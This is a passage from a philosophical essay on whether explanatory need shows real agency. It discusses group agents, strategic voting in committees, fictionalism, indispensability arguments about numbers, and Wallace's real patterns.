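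For example, B does not believe that the candidate deserves tenure, but he may still accept it as the committee's position, sign the letter and defend the decision to the dean. If the committee's belief consists in its members accepting a claim in this way, it reduces to attitudes of A, B and C after all. Theories of this type are popular among philosophers who write about joint belief. Sylvan finds it striking that List and Pettit never discuss them, because such theories explain why groups so often believe what few of their members do.

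List and Pettit also appeal to the fact that a group's belief in one proposition can depend on its members' attitudes to others. Sylvan replies that this is ambiguous and that the only true reading does not help them. "Depend" could refer to how a belief came about or to what it consists in. The committee's view on tenure came about through votes on research and teaching, but it could still consist in what the members now accept about tenure.

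A defender of List and Pettit could reply that the members' vote on the premises settles the committee's conclusion, and that B accepts it because it is already the committee's view. This reply assumes that the procedure alone can give the committee a belief. That is less plausible if B and C would have ignored the result, since a committee hardly seems to believe a conclusion that all its members disregard.

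Sylvan's objection is compatible with the committee having beliefs. A redundant realist holds that group beliefs are real even though an account of the members leaves nothing out. If that position is coherent, an organisation can be an agent even when nobody needs to treat it as one. That possibility is a problem for anyone who thinks that agency requires explanatory need, but List's indicative reading allows for it.

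### Needed by whom?

List and Pettit claim that we need to treat some groups as agents, and Roth distinguishes two things this could mean. One is explanatory indispensability, the claim that an observer's best theory of the social world must refer to group minds, so we should believe in them. The other is practical indispensability, the claim that participants with a common purpose have to keep their group's judgements consistent if they want to achieve anything. Pettit says, for instance, that a political party that contradicted itself would become a laughing stock.

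The explanatory version is only as strong as the theory it relies on. Roth points out that Pettit does not say which theory he has in mind, and that social science has nothing as secure as well-established physics. Many people find group minds so implausible that they would rather give up the theory, and they can turn to individualistic alternatives.

The practical version does not depend on social science, but it needs somebody to have the practical perspective. If the group itself sees that it must be consistent, the argument assumes the group mind it is supposed to establish. Townsend (2013) raises a similar puzzle in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* about Pettit's view that people become a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively. It is hard to see how they could do this as a group unless they were already an agent.

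The obvious answer is that the individual members take it. Roth argues that this weakens the lesson of the discursive dilemma. One of the colleagues in Chicago thinks the train is too slow, yet he gets on. If he has no reason of his own, he is acting irrationally, and we can hardly use his perspective to show that the group must be rational. If he does have a reason, such as an intention to go along with whatever the group decides, his behaviour makes sense. But then his own intention explains it, and the group and its members no longer differ much.

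The explanatory version avoids this difficulty, because a social scientist doesn't need to assume that the members are rational. She could explain the group's actions by its beliefs and goals, and treat the passengers' irrationality as a fact about how the group works. So the dilemma supports the explanatory version more, which is also the version List's test requires.

Practical need is a poor substitute for explanatory need. B may be unable to serve on a committee without thinking of it as having views, but an observer can explain his behaviour by citing this way of thinking without sharing it. An anthropologist can likewise explain a sacrifice by the worshippers' belief in a god that she does not believe in.

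### Members who vote strategically

The discursive dilemma arises only if the members vote for what they believe. Moen argues that they often have a reason not to. Suppose B and C care most about refusing tenure, and they know that the committee will use the premise-based procedure. Sincere votes would give the candidate tenure, so each of them votes against both premises:

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
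| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | No (believes yes) | No | No |
| C | No | No (believes yes) | No |
| Committee | No | No | No |

The dishonest votes remove the inconsistency that the group mind was supposed to correct. One would have been enough, since if B had lied about p and C had voted sincerely, p would still have failed by two votes to one. But B may not know what C will do, and voting against both premises can never help the candidate, so each lies in case the other does not.

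The committee's official position is now that she is neither a good researcher nor a good teacher, although two of its three members think she is a good researcher and two think she is a good teacher. An observer who treats the committee as an agent could say that it refused tenure because it thought badly of her work. That explanation fits the record but is misleading about what the record depended on. If the committee had voted directly on tenure, B and C would have had no reason to disparage her research or her teaching. This change of procedure would have changed what the committee "believed" about her research, with no change in the evidence. We can explain that difference by what B and C wanted, but it makes no sense as a fact about what the committee believed.

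Moen goes further and claims that the members' preferences, not the procedure, determine the outcome. In a later paper, *Groups as fictional agents* (2023), Moen considers members who care most about a premise. If B mainly wants the committee to accept p, and C mainly wants it to accept q, they will vote honestly on the premises. If the only vote is on tenure, they will vote for it against their own judgement, because giving her tenure commits the committee to both premises. The first two rows of the following table give Moen's results, and the third applies the same assumptions to a mixed committee.

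| What B and C care about most | Vote on the premises | Vote on tenure only |
|---|---|---|
| Both want to refuse tenure | Refused | Refused |
| B wants p accepted, C wants q accepted | Given | Given |
| B wants p accepted, C wants to refuse tenure | Refused | Given |

In the mixed case, B has nothing to gain from lying about the premises, so he votes for p and against q. C votes against both. The committee accepts p, rejects q and refuses tenure. If the members vote only on tenure, B supports it for the sake of p and, together with A, outvotes C. So the procedure can matter even when everyone votes strategically. The member-level explanation still holds, since it can include the procedure as one of the circumstances the members respond to, but the claim that preferences alone decide the outcome is too strong.

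Members can also control a group by choosing what it votes on. If B sets the agenda, he can put only the tenure question to the vote when he wants tenure refused, or ask for votes on the premises when he wants the committee to recognise the candidate's research. Better design cannot remove every such opportunity. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when there are at least three possible outcomes, any voting procedure other than a dictatorship is open to manipulation. In 2007, Dietrich and List proved a similar result for judgements on connected propositions.

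A procedure that people could manipulate is harmless if nobody wants to manipulate it. List and Pettit suggest that groups could develop an ethos in which members approve of honest voting and disapprove of strategic voting. Moen doubts that this will work, because members can reward honesty only if they know what the others really believe, and B and C are unlikely to disapprove of a lie that gives both of them what they want. His committees are invented, though, and neither side offers data on how often real members vote strategically.

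Moen accepts that if members did put honesty first, the procedure would determine the group's attitudes and we would have to treat the group as an agent. He concedes more than he needs to. The honest committee gave the candidate tenure because A, B and C had certain beliefs, voted accordingly and counted the votes premise by premise. This explanation does not refer to any beliefs of the committee itself. If a member-level explanation is adequate when the members lie, it should be adequate when they tell the truth. Strategic voting makes the group-level explanation worse, but the member-level explanation is available whether or not members vote strategically.

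### A party that denies what all its members believe

Strategic voting can also make groups hold false beliefs that an observer would not expect. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen (2019) describes a political party that has to decide whether to support policies to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. All three members believe that emissions cause global warming, but two of them, B and C, oppose the policies. They therefore vote against the scientific premise so that the party has no reason to support the policies. The party thus denies something that every member believes and for which the evidence is overwhelming.

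An observer who follows Dennett's principles for ascribing beliefs will predict the party's view wrongly. Dennett requires a special history for a false belief, and here that history is about B and C. Moen concludes that the party has malfunctioned as an intentional system and that we need to look at its parts, as we would with a computer after someone spilled water on the keyboard.

The observer could first try a different attribution, that the party knows the science, wants to avoid the policies and says whatever suits it. People do this too. Moen discusses a woman, Linda, who denies the evidence on climate change because she wants to keep her current level of consumption. He argues that she differs from the party because no smaller agents inside her are lying to get their way. He may be right, but that is a difference in how the denial came about, and a rival politician who treated the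 party as insincere might still predict its statements quite well.

So the example shows that we may need to know about the members to choose between two group-level explanations, one citing an honest mistake and the other a convenient lie. It does not show that the group-level explanation has to fail.

### Are group agents fictions?

Moen concludes that group agency is a useful fiction. He relies on a principle of parsimony from Dennett, that we should attribute no more intelligence, rationality or consciousness to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. He thinks the members' beliefs and desires are enough to understand the group's behaviour.

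Pettit had already argued against this conclusion. Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, distinguishes three versions of fictionalism:

- Group agents are **expressive fictions** if attributing agency to a group is only a metaphor. On this view, "the party wants lower taxes" is a brief way to describe what its members want.
- They are **pragmatic fictions** if the agency really belongs to some individual or set of individuals who speak for the group, such as a ruler or a majority.
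- They are **theoretical fictions** if they have no indispensable role in our theory of the social world, however convenient they may be. Scholars of international relations who model states as agents often see them this way.

Pettit rejects all three, although he agrees that some such talk is metaphorical, as when people describe what the bond market wants. The discursive dilemma is a good argument against the simplest expressive view. If "the committee thinks she deserves tenure" only summarised what its members think, it would be false of the committee that uses the premise-based procedure. The dilemma also counts against a pragmatic view that Pettit finds in the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that the majority could speak for an assembly, because the majority judgments in the first table are inconsistent.

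Moen accepts that group attitudes are not always straightforward aggregates of what members sincerely believe. His fictionalism allows for this. On his view, when we talk about the committee's belief, we are referring to a result that individuals produced by setting the agenda and voting as they did under the rules. The discursive dilemma does not refute this view, because Moen never claimed that a majority of the members share the belief.

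The theoretical version matters most for the test. According to Moen, Pettit relies on Dennett's constitutive reading, on which a group's agency is not fictional if we can successfully interpret the group as an agent. List holds the indicative reading, so he cannot dismiss the fictionalist in this way. He has to argue that real group agency explains the success of such interpretations better than the members' behaviour does, which is the issue in the dispute over the committee.

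In a short piece in *Inquiry*, Pettit (2023) still counts the states that rule our societies as group agents.

### Spiegel's recent criticism

Spiegel thinks that List and Pettit's arguments for group agents are all based on convenience. List and Pettit claim that describing a collective as a single agent is often more parsimonious. She replies that they give no example in which this works without reference to the individuals, and that a shorter description does not show that an additional entity exists. List and Moen could both appeal to parsimony and reach opposite conclusions, because treating the committee as an agent shortens the explanation, while explaining its decision through A, B and C requires fewer agents.

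Spiegel also objects to how List and Pettit use the voting theorems. When a rule fails to produce a consistent result, one could relax its conditions, or say that these people have failed to form a group on this question. She thinks members usually assent to the outcome, whether or not they know about the theorems. This is close to Sylvan's suggestion that members accept what they do not personally believe. Spiegel prefers the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account, in which humans evolved the ability to coordinate their intentions, at first with hunting partners and later through norms that everyone in a culture knows. On this account, there are many synchronised individuals and no additional agent.

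The third argument she criticises is about responsibility. List and Pettit hold that we need group agents to make sense of blaming an organisation as well as individuals. US authorities, for example, fined Facebook about five billion dollars for violating its users' privacy. Spiegel answers that it can be practically impossible to find the individuals responsible in such a large company, which explains the legal practice without showing that Facebook is an agent. The cost of the fine may also fall on employees and investors who knew nothing about the violations.

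Spiegel compares group agents with thermodynamics, which is simpler than the statistical mechanics of particles and, she says, entirely reducible to it. The comparison supports her claim that being convenient does not make an explanation irreducible. But temperature exists even though we can explain it by the motion of molecules. If group agents are like temperature, they would be real even if we could in principle explain everything without them, which is what Sylvan's redundant realist believes. To show that group agents do not exist, Spiegel needs a further reason to treat them differently from temperature.

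She also notes that we already have working theories that derive collective behaviour from individuals, but no scientific theory that replaces an individual's beliefs and desires. In practice, this makes the agent-level explanation easier to replace for a committee than for one of its members.

### What a rival explanation has to do

Much of the disagreement about committees comes from different views of what a member-level explanation may include. An explanation limited to each member's beliefs about tenure fails, as List and Pettit showed, but one that also includes their beliefs about research and teaching, their preferences and the voting procedure explains everything in the example. Allowing the fuller explanation is fairer, because nobody would demand that a neural explanation leave out the connections between neurons, and the voting procedure is what connects the votes of A, B and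 C.

The rival explanation also has to be a good one, and member-level explanations can go wrong in the same way as the story about Dennett's lectern. Moen infers that B and C cared most about the premises when the committee gives the candidate tenure, and most about the conclusion when it refuses. He says that we can understand the outcome as the agenda setter's construction, "whichever way it goes". But an observer who picks the preferences to fit the result can explain any result, so she needs separate evidence of what B and C wanted, such as their emails or their votes in other cases. She may be able to get this evidence for a committee of three, but an outsider usually can't get it for a company with 50,000 employees, so in practice she may have no adequate alternative to the company-level explanation.

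Even with perfect information about the members, which explanation is better depends on the question. Pettit and the philosopher Frank Jackson have argued that higher-level and lower-level explanations give complementary information, and that our purpose determines which we should prefer. Moen does not dispute this in general, but he thinks group-level explanations often add nothing relevant when members act strategically. That is plausible when the question is why a committee called a good researcher a bad one.

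An explanation based on individual managers' decisions is less plausible for an airline that cuts its fares whenever a competitor does, even after all its managers have been replaced. A record of who voted for each cut would not show what the cuts had in common. If almost any group of managers in those posts would have done the same, the airline's aim of keeping its customers is a better candidate for a difference-making cause than any particular manager's wishes. As with the brain, the serious rival explanation is a good summary of the lower-level facts, not a complete list of them. "The managers' bonuses depend on market share" is as short as the explanation based on the airline's aim, and it also covers new managers. A researcher could test the two explanations by seeing what happens when the airline changes its bonus scheme. If the managers stop matching the competitor's fares, their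 own incentives explained the cuts. If the airline finds other ways to keep its customers, its aim explains behaviour that the bonuses do not.

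## The argument from explanatory need to real agency

Suppose the airline does find other ways to keep its customers after its managers' bonuses change, and the airline's aim explains this better than anything about the managers does. A critic can accept that explanation and still deny that the airline has any aims. The critic can likewise say that it is useful to talk as if a taxi driver had intentions, but that this doesn't make them real. List answers with an argument about human beings.

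### List's two premises

The argument concerns choice-making agents, which have goals and purposes, alternative possibilities to choose from, and causal control over what they do. List puts it roughly as follows:

1. Our best explanations of human behaviour depict people as choice-making agents. This depiction is indispensable, and it is compatible with the rest of science.
2. If we have to postulate certain properties or entities in our best explanations of something, and doing so is compatible with the rest of science, we are at least provisionally warranted in taking them to be real.
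3. Therefore, we have at least a provisional warrant for believing that people really are intentional agents, that they really have alternatives, and that they really control what they do.

List supports premise 1 by pointing out that anthropologists, economists, psychologists and sociologists disagree about how to explain human behaviour, but all treat people as agents who represent the world and pursue goals. The dispute about committees and companies is over whether they also satisfy this premise.

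List supports premise 2 by appealing to scientific practice. Physicists believe in particles, fields and forces because their best theories require them, and biologists believe in cells and ecosystems for the same reason. He thinks we should consult the sciences of human behaviour to find out whether agency is real, just as we consult particle physics to find out whether neutrons are real.

The comparison with fields helps him more than his comparison with unemployment. Economists explain unemployment and also use it to explain other things, as psychologists do with beliefs. But a statistician can show that unemployment exists by counting people who want work and have none, even if unemployment explains nothing else. Nobody can count beliefs this way. We know about other people's beliefs mainly through their effects, which is also how physicists know about fields.

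The word "provisionally" limits the conclusion to what present evidence warrants. Chemists once explained combustion by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning materials gave off. Phlogiston never existed, but they may have had some warrant for believing in it while they had no better explanation. List accepts that his argument about agency could fail in the same way. The limitation also makes premise 1 easier to defend, because he only has to compare agent-level explanations with the rivals we have now.

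The compatibility condition excludes anything that explains well but conflicts with established science. It matters most to List's case for alternative possibilities. If physics ruled them out, he says, it might be defensible to treat people's sense of having a choice as a systematic error. He argues that physics does not rule them out, because a system can be deterministic at the physical level and indeterministic at the level of agents.

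Even then, the argument supports the reality only of what the explanations need. A reader of List's blog, Jesús Zamora, objected that we can explain choices by the possibilities people imagine. If someone considers standing up but stays seated, the explanation works whether or not standing up was really possible. List replies that decision theorists distinguish the options a person has from the smaller set the person considers, so they must regard the options the person has as real. But decision theorists could count standing up as an option the person had and mean only that the person would have stood up if they had decided to, which is compatible with determinism at every level. The case for beliefs and desires is stronger, since Zamora's explanation relies on what the person thinks and decides.

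### The same argument about numbers

List's reasoning follows a famous argument in the philosophy of mathematics, which philosophers name after the Americans W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics* sets it out like this:

1. We ought to believe in all and only the entities that are indispensable to our best scientific theories.
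2. Mathematical entities, such as numbers and sets, are indispensable to them.
3. Therefore, we ought to believe in mathematical entities.

Paseau and Baker write in *Indispensability* that Quine's works contain only loose versions of the indispensability argument, and that Putnam stated it more precisely in 1971. Putnam thought it was intellectually dishonest to rely on numbers in science and then deny that they exist, but by 2012 he had rejected key elements of this form of the argument.

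Two doctrines support the first premise of Quine's indispensability argument for mathematical objects. Naturalism, in Quine's sense, is the view that we should look only to science to learn what exists. Confirmational holism is the view that evidence confirms a theory as a whole, including whatever mathematics it uses. List's principle is weaker. It allows that dispensable things may also exist, and it requires a role in explanation, whereas Quine accepted any role that scientists couldn't eliminate.

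The mathematical debate also helps clarify what "indispensable" means. A theorem of the logician William Craig shows that one can always rewrite a theory without some of its vocabulary and keep every consequence stated in the rest, though the result is usually an endless and unilluminating list of axioms. If an entity were dispensable whenever a theory could be rewritten without it, everything would be dispensable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore counts an entity as dispensable only if the theory without it is also attractive by standards such as simplicity, unifying power and explanatory power. By this definition, the Martians' endless list of brain states does not make the taxi driver's intention dispensable, because the list unifies nothing, but a good neural summary might.

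*Mathematical Explanation in Science* (Baker 2009) defends a version closer to List's. Baker argues that we ought to believe in anything that plays an indispensable explanatory role in our best theories, and that numbers do. His example is two kinds of North American cicada that spend 13 and 17 years underground as larvae before emerging briefly as adults. Biologists wondered why both periods are prime numbers. One explanation is that a prime cycle rarely coincides with the cycles of predators or other cicadas. A 16-year cicada would meet a predator with a four-year cycle every time it emerged, while a 17-year cicada would meet it only once in 68 years. If biological constraints limit the cycle to between 14 and 18 years, natural selection should favour 17, the only prime in that range.

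Some critics would rather explain each cicada's period by its own ecological history. Baker answers that two separate histories would leave it a coincidence that both periods are prime. List similarly argues that a physical account of each of the two taxi rides would not show what they have in common.

The philosopher Sorin Bangu objects that "the periods are prime" is already a statement about numbers, so anyone who doubts that numbers exist can deny that there is anything to explain. Baker replies by starting from data that both sides accept, namely that one period is 13 years and the other 17. Logicians can express these facts without referring to numbers. Baker then tentatively proposes that both periods are prime, and keeps the proposal because it leads to the best explanation of the original data.

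Following Bangu, a critic of agency can object that "the driver took the passenger where he asked to go" already describes two agents. List could borrow Baker's reply and start from neutral data, namely the sounds the passenger made and the places where the cars stopped. He would then propose that the rides were responses to requests, and keep that description only if it explained the data better than separate explanations of the sounds and the stops.

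In one respect the argument is more convincing for agency than for numbers. The philosopher Elliott Sober points out that evidence supports a hypothesis only against competitors, and that all scientific theories share the same core of mathematics, so no experiment favours mathematics over an alternative without it. Agent-level explanations do have competitors, such as coin flipping or a device that follows smells, and experiments can favour one over another. An intention, unlike a number, can also make a difference to what happens, whereas there is no situation in which removing the number 17 changes when the cicadas emerge.

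### Infinitely deep water

The philosopher Penelope Maddy objects to the step from indispensability to belief. She argues that scientists do not believe everything their best theories contain, and that their attitudes range from belief through tolerance to rejection. They analyse waves as if the water were infinitely deep, and fluids as if matter were continuous, without believing either. If naturalism means respecting how scientists work, we can't conclude that something exists just because scientists use it in their theories.

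For waves, scientists can remove the false assumption. Small waves of length λ on water of depth h travel at a speed c given by

c² = (gλ/2π) × tanh(2πh/λ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The function tanh gets closer to 1 as the water gets deeper, and the assumption of infinite depth replaces it with exactly 1. In water only half a wavelength deep, its true value is about 0.996, so the simpler formula gets the speed wrong by only 0.2%. The full formula mentions only the real depth, and it also shows why the assumption did no harm. The bottom was too far down to matter, and the water's supposed infinite depth never explained anything.

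This suggests replying to Maddy by distinguishing idealisations we can correct from posits we cannot remove without losing the explanation. Baker makes a related distinction when he says that such idealisations help scientists represent a system but do not explain its behaviour.

The agent-level picture assumes perfect rationality, an idealisation we can correct. Orseau and colleagues corrected it by allowing their agents to make a mistake with probability ε. With the corrected model, we still attribute a goal to the triangle on the screen. If we removed the goal too, we would lose the explanation of why the triangle took a roundabout route to the blue balloon.

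List argues that we should not generally expect to replace a mental state with a physical description. If a physical system has infinitely many possible states, there are uncountably many sets of those states. A language with a countable vocabulary and finite expressions has only countably many expressions. Almost all sets of physical states therefore cannot be defined in physical language, and List thinks the set of states that realise a given intention would have to be a rare exception to be definable.

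But the same reasoning shows that almost all real numbers have no finite definition, and mathematicians can still define π. The intentions that people talk about are only countably many, so all of them could be definable in physical terms. A physical description could also replace an intention in an explanation without defining it exactly. List's argument gives us a reason not to assume that a replacement exists, but it can't show that there is none.

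Atoms are a harder case for List than deep water, because they were not an idealisation. In *On the question of realism*, Maddy (2020) recalls her argument that atoms belonged to the best scientific theory before the physicist Jean Perrin's experiments in the early twentieth century, but that scientists did not fully confirm them until afterwards. Some of Perrin's contemporaries had regarded atomic theory as a useful fiction. Maddy concludes that being indispensable to the best theory is not enough to confirm that something exists, and she presumes that being part of the best explanation isn't either.

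List can answer that he claims only a provisional warrant. Chemists before Perrin had some reason to believe in atoms, and his experiments gave them a much better one. Premise 2 is then defensible as a claim about where belief may reasonably start, but removing serious doubt about agency would require evidence more like Perrin's. One source of such evidence is experiments that change what someone believes, hold other things fixed and record what the person then does.

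### Taking the commitment back

Joseph Melia accepts that scientists cannot do without mathematics, but he still doesn't believe that numbers exist. He thinks we may use numbers to describe the world and then take back the implication that they exist, much as someone may say that every shop in the street shuts on Sundays and then add that the bakery doesn't. The speaker starts with the general claim because it is convenient, then corrects it to say what they meant.

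Melia supports this by considering the role of numbers in science. We can say that one object is 7/11 of a metre from another, but the number only indexes the distance. Nobody thinks the objects are that far apart because they stand in some relation to the number 7/11. His proposal has proved hard to dismiss. In *Good weasel hunting*, Knowles and Liggins judge the three replies that other philosophers had pursued to be unpromising.

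Melia's position supports fictionalism about agency less than it seems to. A fictionalist could try the same move, explaining the taxi ride by the driver's intention and then adding that there are no intentions. But Melia and his main opponent, Mark Colyvan, agree that the decisive question is whether mathematical objects help to explain anything, and Melia thinks they do not. Intentions, however, are included in the explanation of the taxi ride because they help to explain it. Baker observes that it would be peculiar to explain combustion by phlogiston while denying that phlogiston exists. It is just as peculiar to say that the driver turned left because he believed the road was closed, and that he had no beliefs.

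The fictionalist therefore has to argue that beliefs merely index brain states, as numbers index distances. One weakness in this comparison is that we have much less choice about which beliefs to attribute than about which unit to use. We can switch to feet, which changes the number for a distance, and explain everything as well as before, but we would no longer understand the detour if we replaced the driver's belief about the road with one about the weather. We do have some choice about beliefs, as Dennett's two accounts of one woman's beliefs showed.

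Mary Leng defends fictionalism differently. She accepts that the number theory in the cicada case explains something, but thinks it can do so without being true, because the succession of years has the structure the theory describes. Baker replies that showing how a false theory could explain the periods gives us no reason to think the theory is false. Similarly, explaining how someone could seem to see a desk that isn't there gives us no reason to doubt the desk in front of us.

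Leng's idea fits numbers better than beliefs. Years could have the right structure even if numbers didn't exist, because numbers are supposed to be separate objects outside space and time. List defines a belief by its role in producing behaviour. If a brain has states with all the structure that the agent-level explanation describes, including the right causes and effects, then by his definition it has beliefs. Someone who still calls them fictions must be using a definition of belief that requires more than List's.

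### Explanation as a practical virtue

Bas van Fraassen rejects premise 2 more completely. He holds that science aims at empirical adequacy, which a theory has when it is right about everything observable. He considers explanatory power a practical virtue, which makes a theory more useful but gives us no reason to believe what it implies about things we can't observe. On this view, we can accept atomic theory and work with it while remaining agnostic about atoms. Since nobody observes an intention directly, we could likewise accept the agent-level explanation of the taxi ride and remain agnostic about intentions.

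This position is consistent, but it does little to help the sceptics List is answering, who say that people are really just heaps of interacting particles. Particles are unobservable too, so a sceptic who borrows van Fraassen's reason for doubting intentions can no longer claim to know about particles. List argues only that we have as much reason to think agency is real as we do for the entities of physics, and van Fraassen treats the two alike.

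His account also seems to require that some agents exist. He describes scientists who accept theories, believe them to be empirically adequate and pursue an aim, and a practical virtue has to serve somebody's purposes. It would be odd to say this and stay agnostic about whether anyone has beliefs or purposes. Like Dennett's point that the Martians must regard themselves as intentional systems, this counts against doubting that there are any agents, but it does not show that explanatory need is a sign of agency in a particular case.

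Maddy also rejects van Fraassen's agnosticism, but on different grounds. Her ideal inquirer, when asked why she believes in atoms, cites Brownian motion, cloud chambers and electron microscopes, and doesn't see what doubt could remain. Van Fraassen says that the inquirer has misunderstood the question, because he and the realists disagree about the aim of science, not about whether unobservable things exist. If that is their only disagreement, it gives a critic no grounds for saying that people lack beliefs.

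### What Fine's attitude supports

List calls his policy of consulting the relevant science the "naturalistic ontological attitude". He attributes it to Quine and to the philosopher of science Arthur Fine, who calls it the "natural ontological attitude". In the 2019 blog version of the argument, List described the idea as "central to scientific realism", a phrase he left out of the later paper.

Leaving out the natural ontological attitude was right, at least on Fine's account. In the abstract of *And not anti-realism either* (1984), Fine presents the attitude as neither realist nor anti-realist. Rouse, in *Arguing for the Natural Ontological Attitude*, explains that Fine meant it to remove any felt need for a philosophical interpretation of science, not to be another position between realism and anti-realism.

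Fine asks us to accept the well-supported results of science as true in the same ordinary way we accept that there is a chair in the room. He leaves out the realist's further claim that these truths correspond to a world independent of us, as well as anti-realist additions such as a different account of truth or a limit on what we may believe.

Someone with Fine's attitude who accepts the findings of psychology will say that people have beliefs and desires, without adding that this is only a useful way of talking. So the attitude supports List against the fictionalist. It does not support List's further claim that agency is a capacity a system has independently of any observer, because that is the kind of claim realists add. List needs another argument for it, and the evidence that intentions make a difference to behaviour is a more promising start than citing Fine.

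Following scientists' own attitudes also makes a general rule like premise 2 less secure. Some economists treat a utility function as a summary of a person's choices and take no view on the person's mental states. If we share their attitude, we can't infer from their successful use of the function that it describes real desires. Psychologists' research on how people form and revise beliefs is better evidence for real mental states. Quine's naturalism leaves more room to overrule the economists, because he regarded philosophy as continuous with science. Colyvan replies to Maddy along these lines. According to *Indispensability and Naturalism* (Anderson 2001), he thinks her conception of naturalism is unsatisfactory.

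Critics also doubt that Fine's middle position is stable. Some think it is really a form of realism, while van Fraassen thinks it could fit his own view with minor changes. If van Fraassen is right, someone could adopt Fine's position and remain agnostic about intentions.

### Fluids and beliefs

Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, defends a principle like List's for physics, where we know more about how the levels are related. His example is a sealed box of fluid. Physicists can describe its contents as about 10²⁴ molecules, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ numbers for their positions and velocities. They can also describe the contents as a continuous fluid whose density, pressure and temperature vary across the box. The molecular theory contains no fluid, so we may wonder whether there really is one.

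Wallace uses what he calls Dennett's criterion to decide whether a large-scale object such as the fluid is real. A large-scale object is a pattern, and whether the pattern is real depends on how useful the theories that include it are, above all on their explanatory power and predictive reliability. He does not think the fluid is simply the sum of the molecules, because they are scattered through empty space and the fluid in the theory is a smooth continuum. He also rejects the view that the fluid is only a convenient way of talking. Molecules are not fundamental either, so the same reasoning would make them only a way of talking too, along with electrons and probably even space and time.

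This criterion supports a different reply to Maddy's example of continuous matter. According to Wallace, we can truthfully call the fluid continuous because a continuum is the best description of the pattern that the molecules form, and the description is false only of the molecules. A driver could likewise have a single, simple intention even if nothing single or simple in his brain corresponded to it.

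Wallace's case also suggests that List assumes more than his argument needs. Physicists have derived much of fluid dynamics from the behaviour of molecules, and they still regard fluids as real. If explaining fluids at a lower level doesn't make them unreal, explaining intentions through neuroscience need not make them unreal either. List could then drop his claim that nobody can reduce intentions to physical states and keep his conclusion about agency.

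However, the derivation is part of the reason to accept fluids as real. Wallace says that physicists readily accept new higher-level objects, but only if they belong to a theory derived or constructed from lower-level physics. For cognition, he thinks we have at most "suggestive fragments" of a reduction. So fluids have a kind of support that beliefs still lack, and List's claim that the two cases are no different is too strong.

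The criterion also implies that more things are real than some people will accept. Wallace has used it to argue that the many worlds in one interpretation of quantum mechanics are real, where the worlds are patterns in an evolving quantum system. Anyone who finds that conclusion incredible has a reason to require more than usefulness, and indispensability is an obvious candidate for the stronger requirement.

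Wallace questions what the word "real" adds. A scientist who uses a pattern and calls it real works in the same way as a colleague who uses it without the label. Wallace suggests asking people who study fluids whether fluids are real or the word "fluid" is only shorthand for atoms, and he thinks science has no answer. This is awkward for List, who expects the sciences of human behaviour to settle the corresponding question about agency.

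Wallace's solution is to treat questions about what exists as secondary. A theory in physics represents the world through its mathematics, and listing its objects means choosing the most helpful way to put that mathematics into words. Fluids exist because our best description at their scale refers to them, and atoms exist for the same reason at a smaller scale. Wallace tentatively extends this to psychology, although its theories are mostly not mathematical, and concludes that people have beliefs at the scales and in the circumstances where the intentional stance works. This would treat agents and particles equally, as List wants, but only by making both depend partly on which description we find most helpful. Ladyman and Ross tried to avoid this dependence by replacing usefulness with how far a pattern compresses the data, but Wallace asks how anyone could know that compression is the right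 replacement.

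## The objection that explanatory need is not a fact about the system

On Wallace's account, agents and particles both exist partly because of which descriptions people find most helpful. But a description has to help somebody, and people differ in what they know and what they want to know. Critics can turn this into an objection to the whole test:

1. Whether anyone needs an agent-level explanation of a system depends on what the explainers know, what they can calculate and which questions they ask.
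2. Whether the system is an agent does not depend on any of those things.
3. Therefore, the need for an agent-level explanation cannot settle whether the system is an agent.

Suppose a company has a machine that plans its deliveries, and only one engineer understands how it works. She can explain every route from her design notes. Then she retires and the notes burn. Her colleagues can now make sense of the routes only by asking what the machine knows about the traffic and what it is trying to achieve. The machine runs exactly as before, so it would be absurd to say that losing the engineer and her notes turned it into an agent.

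The objection is incomplete, because explanatory need depends on the system as well as the explainer. Similarly, whether a woman needs a ladder to reach a shelf depends on the shelf's height as well as her own. "Settle" can also mean either "make true" or "show to be true". The woman's need for a ladder does not make the shelf high, but if we know that she is tall, it shows us that the shelf is high.

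Defenders of the test can therefore answer in two ways. On the constitutive reading, they deny that agency is independent of explanation. But if agency consists in being explicable, it seems to vary with the observer. On the indicative reading, they accept that agency is independent of explanation and treat explanatory need as evidence of it. They then have to say what agency is, and a critic will ask why we don't look for that directly.

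| | Constitutive reading | Indicative reading |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a system an agent? | We can explain it from the intentional stance | It has states that work as beliefs and desires |
| What if observers learn the mechanism and stop needing the stance? | The system may stop being an agent | Only the evidence changes |
| Can a system pass the test without being an agent? | No | Yes |
| What if two conflicting accounts of its beliefs explain it equally well? | No further fact makes one of them right | One may be right, though the explanations don't reveal which |
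| What do defenders still owe? | A standard that does not vary from one explainer to another | A definition of agency that does not mention explainers |

### Whose explanations count

In *Interpretivism*, Byrne finds a bold form of the constitutive view in the writings of Dennett and the philosopher Donald Davidson. On this view, we can know without investigation that our best judgements of what people believe and want match the truth. Byrne illustrates it with an Ideal Interpreter, an idealised human being who can discover exactly what anyone believes and desires. *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence* (Curry 2021) describes a view on which to believe something is to be aptly interpretable as believing it. On that view, people's beliefs exist only in relation to interpretation, but they need not be accessible to anyone.

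Curry explains that Byrne posed a dilemma for such views, which must say that beliefs exist relative either to an ideal interpreter or to individual ones. Curry thinks recent work on folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's behavior by their beliefs and desires, undermines the dilemma.

Even if Curry is right, the dilemma is harder to escape if a system's agency depends on whether interpreters need to interpret it, and not just on whether they can. An ideal interpreter could interpret everyone, but the more we idealise her, the less she needs to. With unlimited data and computing power, she could predict people without the intentional stance, as Nozick's Martians do. Ordinary interpreters need the intentional stance, but their needs differ, as they did for the engineer and her colleagues.

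Dennett's best defence of the constitutive reading therefore relies on the standard he applied to the printed bars, which doesn't mention need. By that standard, a pattern that allows a shorter description is real even if nobody has found that description. Creatures with other senses or interests might easily notice patterns that we can't. If someone converted the printed bars into a string of hexadecimal (base-16) digits, we would probably see no order in it, but Dennett thinks the pattern would still be there.

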